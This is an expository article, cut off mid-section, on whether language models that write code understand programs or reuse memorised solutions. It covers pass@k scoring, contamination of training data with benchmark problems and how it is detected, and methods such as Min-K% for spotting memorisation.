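# Can AI systems model programs abstractly? Testing code generation beyond memorised problems

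## What would it mean to model a program abstractly?

Large language models write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Since 2021 researchers have mostly judged this ability by running the programs and counting how many give the right results. This count doesn't show how a model arrived at its code. The model may have worked out what the program had to do, or it may have reused a solution from its training data. Abstract program modelling is, roughly, the ability to work out what a program has to do. The phrase has no standard definition, and neither do related words such as "understanding".

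A program is a set of written instructions that a computer can carry out. Its syntax is the form of that text, which follows rules about where each symbol may appear. Its semantics is what happens when the computer runs it. A programmer can rename every variable without changing the semantics, but changing a single `<` to `<=` can make the program do the wrong thing.

A specification states what a program should do. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Raymond Turner's view that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over a program, meaning that if the two disagree, the program is wrong. The same article arranges computing systems in levels, from a customer's intention down through specification, algorithm and source code to the running machine. Each level can be implemented in more than one way at the level below. For example,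 several algorithms can meet the same specification, and programmers can write the same algorithm in dozens of languages.

Take a checker for balanced brackets, a common exercise for beginners. The specification: return true exactly when every bracket has a partner of its own kind and the pairs nest properly, so that `([])` passes and `([)]` fails. In the language Python it might look like this:

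```python
def balanced(s):
    partner = {")": "(", "]": "[", "}": "{"}
    stack = []
    for ch in s:
        if ch in "([{":
            stack.append(ch)
        elif ch in partner:
            if not stack or stack.pop() != partner[ch]:
                return False
    return not stack
```

The list called `stack` is the function's state. After the function processes each character, `stack` holds exactly the unmatched opening brackets, in order of appearance. A statement like this, which is true after every pass through the loop, is called an invariant. Someone who understands the invariant can rebuild the function in another form, which is hard to do after only memorising its ten lines.

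A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. Pretraining is the long first stage, which uses a broad mass of text. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) used 2.81 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Post-training is the refinement that follows. Efforts to improve models increasingly focus on it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) produced Codex, an early example of such further training, by training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, where programmers share code.

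### What a passed test measures

Chen and colleagues also released HumanEval, which set the pattern for later benchmarks for code generation. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed rule for scoring. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, each with a function's name and inputs, a description in English, and an average of 7.7 tests. The model receives the name, inputs and description but not the tests, and its code counts as correct only if it passes every test.

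Earlier work had mostly compared generated code with a reference answer, which fails because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that BLEU scores, which measure textual similarity, overlapped too much between Codex's right and wrong solutions to tell them apart. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held answers to many known exercises, including more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

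MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which Austin and colleagues released the same year, has 974 tasks for entry-level programmers. Each task usually has a one-sentence description and three tests, and the median solution is five lines long. The prompt includes the three tests, so a program could pass them by just returning the expected answers. Austin and colleagues checked for this and found that solutions also passed further tests, with occasional exceptions.

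Their largest model found a working program for 59.6% of the tasks when given 80 attempts at each. Yet the same models were generally unable to predict a program's output for a given input, even after extra training on making such predictions. Models have improved a lot since 2021, so the result is dated, but it still shows that writing working programs and knowing what programs do are separable abilities.

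The number of attempts matters because a model can produce different code each time it gets the same prompt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. To estimate it, researchers draw n samples for a problem (n at least as large as k), count the c samples that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples, picked at random from the n, are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it as the share of k-sized draws with at least one success in them.

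Suppose a model produces ten programs for a problem and three pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to pick five of the seven failures and 252 ways to pick any five of the ten programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating each attempt as an independent 30% chance gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, which is too low because it allows the same failed program to be picked twice in one draw. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

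Results depend heavily on the choice of k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. One of the example problems had a success rate of 0.005 per sample, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred samples. It would be odd to say that a model firmly grasps a program it gets right once in two hundred attempts. Even so, the protocol is still in use. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for generating code in several languages, uses pass@1 on hidden tests as its main measure.

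Hidden tests can also miss errors, since a handful of inputs can't cover a specification. If the bracket checker used a single counter instead of a stack, going up for any opener and down for any closer, it would still get `(())`, `())` and `((` right. Only a test that mixes kinds of bracket, such as `(]`, would expose the error. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, point out that pass rates on HumanEval fell substantially when other researchers added tests.

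### A working definition

Abstract program modelling means forming and using a model of what a program does (its state, rules and invariants) that does not depend on the program's particular text. Its opposite is pattern reuse, which means producing code by adapting solutions from training, in a way that fails when the surface pattern no longer fits.

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a study of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, treats abstract reasoning as finding a general pattern in a few examples and applying it to new cases. Programmers do this when nobody has stated the rule, but more often they have the rule in words and must work out what it implies.

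Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, come closer. They complain that understanding "remains ill-defined" and then define it, for algorithms, by what it enables someone to do. Their scale has five levels, which they illustrate with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

1. Get the answer for an easy pair of numbers.
2. Show each step of the calculation.
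3. Write the method out as code or exact instructions.
4. Explain it to a given audience, or find an input that makes it behave in a given way.
5. Reason about what happens when the algorithm or its input changes.

They note that a hard-coded script could manage the first three levels, the third of which is writing correct code. On this scale, passing HumanEval is by itself evidence of shallow learning and does not test the deeper levels.

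### Three routes to the same ten lines

Maveli and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can produce correct code. Recitation replays stored code nearly word for word. Retrieval rebuilds a known algorithm from memory, possibly in a form that never occurred in training. Synthesis derives a solution that the model has not seen in that form. Recitation fails as soon as the expected text is missing, and retrieval gets worse as the surface form drifts away from the training data. Synthesis can cope with both changes, but it can still fail because the problem is new and the derivation goes wrong.

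Suppose a model answers a request for a bracket checker with the ten lines above. It may have stored those exact lines from a tutorial. It may have stored only the method (push openers, pop on closers, end with nothing left) and written it out in Python. Or it may have derived the method: the latest bracket to open must be the first to close, so the function needs a record that returns the newest item first, and a Python list will do. Tests can't distinguish these cases because they examine what the code does, and the cases differ only in where the code came from. Unusual wording wouldn't show that the model derived the method either, since retrieval also produces new wording.

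Maveli and colleagues concede that, in their own work, outputs alone cannot fully distinguish retrieval from synthesis. Telling them apart would require tracing which training examples caused a given answer, or finding probes on which a retrieved program and a synthesised one would behave differently.

Retrieval is the hardest of the three to classify. By their definition, a model that retrieves an algorithm has encoded the algorithm's structure and invariants in its parameters and can express them in forms it has not seen verbatim. Under the working definition above, that is a fair amount of abstract modelling. So some retrieval counts as abstraction and some as pattern reuse, depending on whether the model can still use the remembered algorithm when the surface form changes.

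### Four signs of abstraction

A tester can't tell from one correct answer how a system produced it, but might be able to tell from several related answers. The working definition implies four things a tester can check, and the bracket checker can illustrate all four.

If an AI system's model of a program does not depend on the wording of the problem, changing only the wording should not matter. A tester can rename `balanced` to `f`, swap the brackets for pairs of letters, or recast the problem as a story about visitors who enter and leave nested rooms. The correct program stays the same except for names. If the system still solves the problem, that is decent evidence that it is not reciting a single stored text. It is weak evidence against anything subtler, because a popular exercise circulates in many wordings and the system may have been trained on plenty of them.

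A harder check keeps the wording nearly the same but changes the meaning. Suppose pairs may cross, so that `([)]` counts as balanced, and the only requirement is that each closing bracket has an earlier opener of its own kind and no opener is left over. This changes one sentence of the specification, but the function now needs three counters instead of a stack, one for each kind of bracket, which must never fall below zero and must all end at zero. A model that still writes the stack because the request looks like the original bracket problem is clearly reusing a pattern. Reid and Vempala put reasoning about altered algorithms at the top of their scale.

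An abstract model should also work where Python habits don't help. Suppose a language new to the model has whole numbers and loops but no lists. A program can still store a stack of brackets in a single integer s, which starts at 0. If the opening brackets are numbered 1, 2 and 3, pushing bracket d replaces s with 4s + d. Popping divides s by 4, with the remainder giving the bracket and the quotient becoming the new s. Pushing `(` and then `[` takes s from 0 to 1 to 6. Popping gives remainder 2, which is `[`, and leaves 1. This program shares hardly a line with the original but keeps the same invariant. Success on a task like this is strong evidence of an abstract model. Failure is harder to interpret, since a model may have the right idea but get the syntax wrong. Maveli and colleagues, whose own benchmark moves familiar algorithms between languages and input formats, acknowledge that in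 the rarer languages they cannot tell failed retrieval from a lack of training data.

Modelling a program abstractly would also involve combining techniques. Suppose a system is asked for a checker that ignores brackets inside quotation marks and reports the position of the earliest unclosed bracket. Skipping quoted text and recording positions are both standard techniques, but the parts of the program interfere with each other. The function must stop pushing and popping inside quotes, and the stack must hold positions along with brackets. The original ten-line checker rejects `print(":)")` because the parenthesis in the smiley closes the bracket too early.

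Soloway (1986), in *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations*, reports from analyses of thousands of student programs that human beginners, too, have significant trouble merging two familiar pieces. In one example, a student's program for averaging daily rainfall, the check for negative entries and the main loop were each fine, but the student put the check before the loop, so it screened only the first entry.

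### Skill, or the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles (small coloured grids, each set with its own hidden rule), has a more basic complaint about tests of skill, which is that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill and so masks how well a system generalises by itself. ARC Prize, which runs competitions on the puzzles, repeats Chollet's definition of a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes into account what the system had built in at the start, how much experience it has had, and how hard the generalisation is.

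For code, this means that a pass rate is incomplete, because it doesn't account for how much training a model needed to reach it. Suppose two models both solve 90% of a benchmark, one after training on a million contest solutions and the other after a few thousand. Other things being equal, the second ranks far higher on Chollet's measure, even though both have the same pass@k score.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. That objection seems right, but it matters little here because the question is about programs, not intelligence in general. A more serious, practical problem is that applying the measure requires knowing a model's experience, which outsiders rarely do. Gendron and colleagues say that language models are hard to evaluate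 because information about their training sets is lacking.

The rival view is that human programming is also mostly reliable reuse, so a model that does the same is not second-rate. Psychologists of programming have held something like this for decades. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts know "plans", which are generic program fragments for stereotyped situations, and conventions for composing them. Their experiments supported the idea. For Soloway, seeing a new problem in terms of old ones is a hallmark of expertise. He also cites a classic experiment in which chess masters recalled the pieces on a meaningful board better than novices did, but not on a board with randomly placed pieces. If failing without familiar patterns is evidence of mere reuse, then chess masters are also merely reusing patterns, at least when they remember positions.

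Software itself supports the rival view up to a point. In 2010 Gabel and Su, in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, measured how much of each of 6,000 projects one could assemble by copying stretches of code from the others, in a corpus of 420 million lines. Tokens here are the words and symbols of the programming language, and the figures are medians for exact matches once the researchers had set aside differences in variable names:

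| Length of the copied stretch | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about one line) | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| 20 tokens | 59.5% | 48.1% | 72.2% |
| 35 tokens | 14.8% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 4.5% | 1.6% | 4.9% |

Nearly every line of code has a duplicate somewhere, but hardly any stretch of 77 tokens does. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) concludes that grammar only partly explains why code is more repetitive than English, and that people also choose to write it that way. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, attribute this preference to human readers finding familiar forms easier to follow.

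So the rival view is right about individual lines of code but wrong, or at least incomplete, about whole programs. A program usually combines familiar parts in a new way, and the programmer has to see that the combination will work. Soloway's experts have a library of plans and can also explain why a given plan meets a given goal, which is close to what the working definition requires.

### Abstraction as reuse at a distance

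The two views can be reconciled, because abstraction is itself a way of reusing things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of procedural abstraction, in which a programmer who needs the same code again gives it a name and a parameter, and can then use it anywhere. Soloway's plans work similarly. His template for reading numbers until a stop signal and adding them up isn't tied to any language, so an expert can write it in Pascal or C. With small changes, it also fits the problem of detecting a single "F" in a run of "T"s, which on the surface has nothing to do with sums.

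The bracket checker shows that there is no clear point where reuse stops and abstraction begins. Copying the ten lines reuses a text, and copying them with new names reuses it loosely. Writing push-and-pop in a language without lists reuses an algorithm. Checking the tags on a web page by keeping a record of what is still open reuses an idea about nesting. Swapping the stack for counters when pairs may cross reuses only the habit of asking what the function has to remember. Each example draws on something old, but what it reuses is less tied to any particular text than in the example before.

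An AI system can therefore model sorting and searching programs quite abstractly but rarer kinds hardly at all. How much abstraction a task takes also depends on what the system has seen in training. A system that has seen only the ordinary brackets checker needs some abstraction to write the crossing-brackets one, while a system that had the answer in its training data needs none.

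## How much benchmark material is in the training data?

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or equivalent material, in a model's training data. The simplest way to detect it is to search that data, but few developers publish it. The best current exception is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training text along with the models. For most other models, outsiders have to infer contamination from the models' behaviour. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) does this for several recent models and reports that the problem has worsened sharply.

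Contamination takes several forms. An exact duplicate is a word-for-word copy of a test problem. A semantic duplicate is worded differently but teaches how to solve the test problem. It may paraphrase the problem, restate it in another human or programming language, or include it as one part of a harder problem. It may also tell a completely different story but have the same algorithm as its solution.

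### Matching the text

Most developers look for contamination by matching text. They list every n-gram (a run of n consecutive words or tokens) in a benchmark and search the training documents for the same runs. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 with GPT-3, and for shared stretches of 50 characters with GPT-4. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a group of open models, reports a scan of all their training data for runs of eight from 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents matched. The paper acknowledges that the scan can't find paraphrased or translated test items, so the figure counts only near-copies.

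An example from MBPP shows how little rewriting it takes to escape. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, matched a test problem about the volume of a sphere with a C function in Olmo 3's training data. These are the lines that do the work, first from the benchmark's solution and then from the training file:

```
volume = (4/3) * math.pi * r * r * r
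return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3);
```

The longest run they share is the six symbols `(4/3) *`, which is too short to be caught by filters with a minimum match of eight tokens, 13 tokens or 50 characters.

Text filters also remove a lot of code that matches a benchmark only by coincidence. In a case study in *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, a 13-token filter removed 907 of 404,720 files. A generic way of splitting a list in PHP accounted for 380 of them, and most of the rest were probably harmless too. *ReMaRL* (2026) describes a similar problem with a set of training exercises. The set contained a clear near-duplicate of HumanEval's problem 117, but the 156 items set aside as suspicious also included common beginner exercises, which are so short that a coincidental match can look like a leak.

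### Matching the structure

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, comparing programs by both text and structure. They scored passages by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They then ran the 500 closest programs for each problem through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses. Dolos compares syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest but omit the names. They gave each program the higher of its two scores, on a scale up to 100.

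One MBPP function checks whether all the numbers in a list are different by comparing the list's length with the length of the set of its values. The Stack contained a function, `is_simple`, that ran the same check on a graph and scored 79 for spelling similarity and 93 for structural similarity. Structural matching also makes mistakes. A nearly identical copy of another solution scored zero because someone had commented out most of it. A function that counts values of at most zero perfectly matched one that counts values of at least zero, although the two do opposite jobs.

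Riddell and colleagues found perfect matches for 12.2% of HumanEval solutions in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack. For MBPP, the shares were 3.6% and 20.8%. The Stack's makers had already tried to filter both benchmarks out of it by matching strings.

The largest StarCoderBase model, trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in the Stack and 33.8% of the others. To check whether the 104 were just easier, Riddell and colleagues used CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, where only two of the 104 had a match. It solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole. The 104 were, if anything, harder for a model whose training data contained almost none of the answers, which is good evidence that exposure to the answers helped StarCoderBase. Exposure didn't guarantee success, though. Asked for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on, StarCoderBase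 added up every number below n, even though its training data contained ten or more programs similar to the right one.

### Matching the meaning

To find duplicates that share neither text nor structure, researchers use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If the lists for two texts are a and b, it is

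cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of how models depend on one another, records that Nvidia filtered training data for its Nemotron models this way, against HumanEval, MBPP and two other code benchmarks.

Similarity filters can remove too much, because two problems can be about the same thing without having the same solution. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) tested a rule that drops every training item whose similarity to a test item is above 0.80, and 88% of the sampled removals were mistakes. A better embedding didn't fix this, but judging each pair separately helped.

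Nvidia has since adopted such a procedure, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). N-grams and embeddings produce a shortlist of pairs, and a language model then classifies each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or harmless. The developers tested the language model on more than 10,000 disguised versions of questions from two benchmarks. It caught 87.5% of them for one benchmark and 79.1% for the other, and wrongly flagged one harmless item. The full procedure removed 20,671 samples from the real post-training data, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

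### The search of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues found far more, probably because they searched more deeply and used a broader definition. Under their definition, which they call functional, a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. This includes harder problems that contain the test problem, and problems with a different story but the same algorithm.

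They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in five datasets. For each test problem, they took 100 candidates per dataset from the closest 0.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have one. The closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of the Codeforces problems, so a search that checked only the closest match would have missed most of the contamination.

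Only a minority of these pairs are what most people would call leaks. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of them by type, and the main types were:

| Type of duplicate | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, different problem statement | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| Training problem is a generalisation of the test problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same problem in other words | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
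| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |

The first two types fit the definition only loosely. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any contiguous part of a list of integers. The same solution works for both, but only if the solver thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. That step is most of the difficulty, and a model that makes it unaided is doing something close to abstraction. Learning the second problem is probably not enough to solve the first.

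The judge made mistakes too. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, it recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. When the test problem was only a special case or component of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any kind of non-duplicate as duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds.

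This is convincing for MBPP, because about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. It is less convincing for Codeforces, where the search confirmed roughly one in 200 candidates (1,150 pairs, from up to 500 candidates for each problem). A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce that many by itself, and the hand-labelled sample had only 23 unrelated Codeforces pairs, too few to rule out such a rate. The second judge is meant to catch these errors, and some of the pairs are clearly genuine, but the 76% could be too high as well as too low.

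For MBPP, the judge also had instructions to compare the tasks and ignore the code. The sphere function above counts as equivalent even though it returns the wrong volume, because `4/3` in C is whole-number division and gives 1.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran standard filters on the confirmed pairs to see how many they would remove:

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
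| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The Olmo team had filtered its data before release, which may have removed the easiest cases, so the table probably understates how much such filters catch in raw data. They still miss nearly all of what is left. They can also miss exact copies, which they are mainly meant to catch. Olmo 3's post-training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles on which the team had reported scores. The team has since corrected this.

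### Whether duplicates raise scores

A duplicate in the training data may have no effect on the model. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split a benchmark into halves and finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 (trained it further on a small dataset) on duplicates of problems from only one half. They then tested the model on the original problems from both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. If the score rises on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalisation, meaning that what the model learned helps with new problems only if they come from the same benchmark.

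The code results came from MBPP, with HumanEval as the control. The duplicates were new paraphrases of the tasks, with new Python solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written to be structurally different. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Finetuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
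| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies mostly helped with the problems they copied. Semantic duplicates helped less with the duplicated problems but more with everything else, and the largest gain was on HumanEval. Because the improvement extended to this related benchmark, it doesn't fit Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of shallow generalisation. In *soft contamination*, an earlier version of the paper on co-author Gavin Leech's website, they guess that the rewritten solutions were varied enough to require some generalisation. Or the small model may simply have learned better Python from a much stronger one. The numbers are also noisy. If the scores are treated as independent, the gain on the unseen half is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the HumanEval gain is a little over twice its standard error.

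The story puzzles fit the pattern much better. MuSR's murder mysteries are long narratives generated from trees of facts, and the model must pick the killer from two suspects. Olmo 3 started at 66.0% and rose to between 85% and 88% on both halves, whether it trained on exact copies or on new stories from the same or slightly altered trees. Its score on TrueDetective, a set of detective stories used as a control, stayed flat.

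On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered set lowered accuracy by more than eight points. These figures are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark.

All of these experiments used concentrated doses of duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a dose that they consider natural. For MBPP, 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates, and 0.4 × 0.001 gives 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items for any one problem. They finetuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, the accuracy on the 125 problems without duplicates was:

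| Model | Clean data | With duplicates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

The gains are statistically significant in all three models. However, calling the duplication rate "natural" is generous, because it comes from MBPP, whose tasks are very common, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The rate also looks high for MBPP itself. At 4 in 10,000 for each of the 257 test problems, duplicates would make up about a tenth of all training items, unless many items duplicate several problems at once. Part of Olmo's gain also comes from a decline in the clean run, whose score on these problems fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the second half of training. The experiment shows that modest amounts of duplication can raise held-out scores in small models. It doesn't show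 how much duplication has raised any published score, and nobody has run it on code.

### Copies of the test and copies of the logic

With word-for-word copies and very small models, the gains don't spread to other problems at all. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing zero to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the scores, but at around a hundred, scores jumped to the maximum.

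Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Accuracy fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had not been trained on the test, so the contaminated models had been reproducing memorised answers.

The recitation was also sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores by a factor of 40. Scores fell more for longer solutions, because one wrong token can make the model depart from the memorised text, and a longer solution has more tokens that can go wrong.

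A single copy still left a trace. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the models' prediction error on the test set to the curve

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where C is the computing power spent on training, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the floor that no amount of computing power gets below. On clean data the floor was 3.594. Nearly all the models that had trained on even one copy had errors below it. If the curve holds, one copy of the test bought more than unlimited training on clean data could. But these models had almost no mathematical ability to begin with, so they could hardly have done anything except recite. A large model with the same copies in its data might behave differently.

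Larger models can also memorise what a piece of code does without repeating its text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) call this functional memorisation in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They compared a version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that had trained on a particular collection of code (the target) with an earlier version that had not (the reference). Both received the first line of a function from that collection and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had to write the rest of the function.

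A coding agent then ran the original function and each model's version on about ten inputs and compared their behaviour, including return values, errors and changes to files. A function counted as functionally memorised if the target model's version matched the original's behaviour on at least 80% of the inputs, its text was not close to the original, and the reference model's version failed to match. Between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, depending on the dataset and programming language. A textual similarity check would have missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour the target reproduced and the reference did not.

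In one case the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model restructured the code completely but used the same values. These can't be worked out from the function's first line, so the model must have retrieved them from its training data.

Semantic duplicates in the training data seem to encourage a model to reproduce a function's behaviour without copying its text. Python functions that the target model reproduced in this way had an average of 83 close semantic relatives in the training data, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. Training on many versions of the same logic may teach a model the logic rather than the text of any one version.

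Meeus and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The target had trained on much more than the functions under study, so it may simply have been better at programming than the reference. That could explain some of the matches, but not the city values.

### Isn't this just learning?

A sceptic could reply that learning from equivalent problems is still learning. If a student practises finding the largest sum in a list and then recognises the same problem in an exam question about a string of 0s and 1s, the student has learned something, and nobody would call the exam contaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a version of this objection. They suggest that developers may be trying to bring every common task into the training data, and that shallow generalisation may not matter if the resulting models are useful. They accept this point, but argue that developers should then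 say so openly, and that even perfect interpolation between known examples may not be equivalent to handling problems unlike any of them.

The reply is a good defence of the models' usefulness but a weaker defence of their scores. People use a benchmark score to predict how a model will do on other problems. If every benchmark problem closely resembles some in the training data, the score predicts performance on other problems that do too, but is weak evidence of performance on problems that don't.

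Related benchmarks are a reasonable way to test whether a model has learned something broader, but two of the three controls for the Olmo 3 experiments were poor. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. Qwen3-8B did improve modestly on TrueDetective in the natural-dose experiment. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, and there is little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help with science.

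HumanEval was the only control that was both similar to its target and within the model's abilities, and it was the one whose score rose. So for code, the best evidence in the study favours the sceptic. Training on varied solutions to one set of problems appears to have taught the model something it could use on another set, while exact copies taught it little beyond the answers. But HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python functions, so the model only had to apply what it learned to similar problems.

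## How can memorisation be detected when the training data are secret?

When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders can still send a model text and examine its output. Researchers have built five main checks for memorisation this way. Three of them need token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token is to come next. Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities, but commercial services often return only the finished text.

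| Check | Sign of contamination | What it judges | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The model supplies a hidden part of a problem or solution | One problem | Not needed |
| Min-K% | Even the least likely tokens of a text have fairly high probabilities | One text | Needed |
| Order test | The published order of the problems is more probable than shuffled orders | A whole benchmark | Needed |
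| CDD | Repeated answers to the same prompt are nearly identical | One problem | Not needed |
| CoDeC | Confidence falls when other problems from the benchmark are in the prompt | A whole benchmark | Needed |

### Filling in a hidden part

The simplest check is to hide part of a test problem or its solution and ask the model for the missing text. If nobody could work out the hidden part from the rest, a model that supplies it word for word has almost certainly seen it before, but text that meets this condition is hard to find.

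Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models for memorisation with 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In one version they hid a wrong answer option, and in another they hid a long word from the question. On average the models reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options and 47.4% of the hidden words exactly. When Reddy M and Karmakar also counted options that were at least half right, they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

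That figure is surely too high, because it comes from comparing the hidden-word results with random guesses from the whole vocabulary, and a fluent reader can often fill a blank from context. Correctly filling in a hidden wrong option is better evidence, although some of those can be guessed too. If the other three options are 1, 2 and 4, the missing one is probably 3. Code can also be guessed from context. Given the first four lines of the bracket checker, a competent programmer might write the remaining six almost exactly.

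### Unusually high probabilities

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words that a model would not expect. Their check, Min-K%, takes the probability of each token given the tokens before it, keeps only the k% with the lowest probabilities, and averages their logarithms:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

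The sum runs over the E tokens the method keeps. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best. If the score is above a threshold, the model was probably trained on the text.

Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72 on Wikipedia articles. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. The seen articles dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones described events from 2023 on, so some of the difference in scores may have come from the novelty of the events. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that Min-K% averaged between 0.56 and 0.62 across five models, depending on the length of the text, and lower still for paraphrases. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024) also reports generally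 low performance for checks of this type.

According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), the typical error is to flag an unseen text as training data because it consists of common words. This is a serious weakness for code, which is repetitive. A model will give `for i in range(n):` a high probability whether or not it has seen the file.

### A preference for the published order

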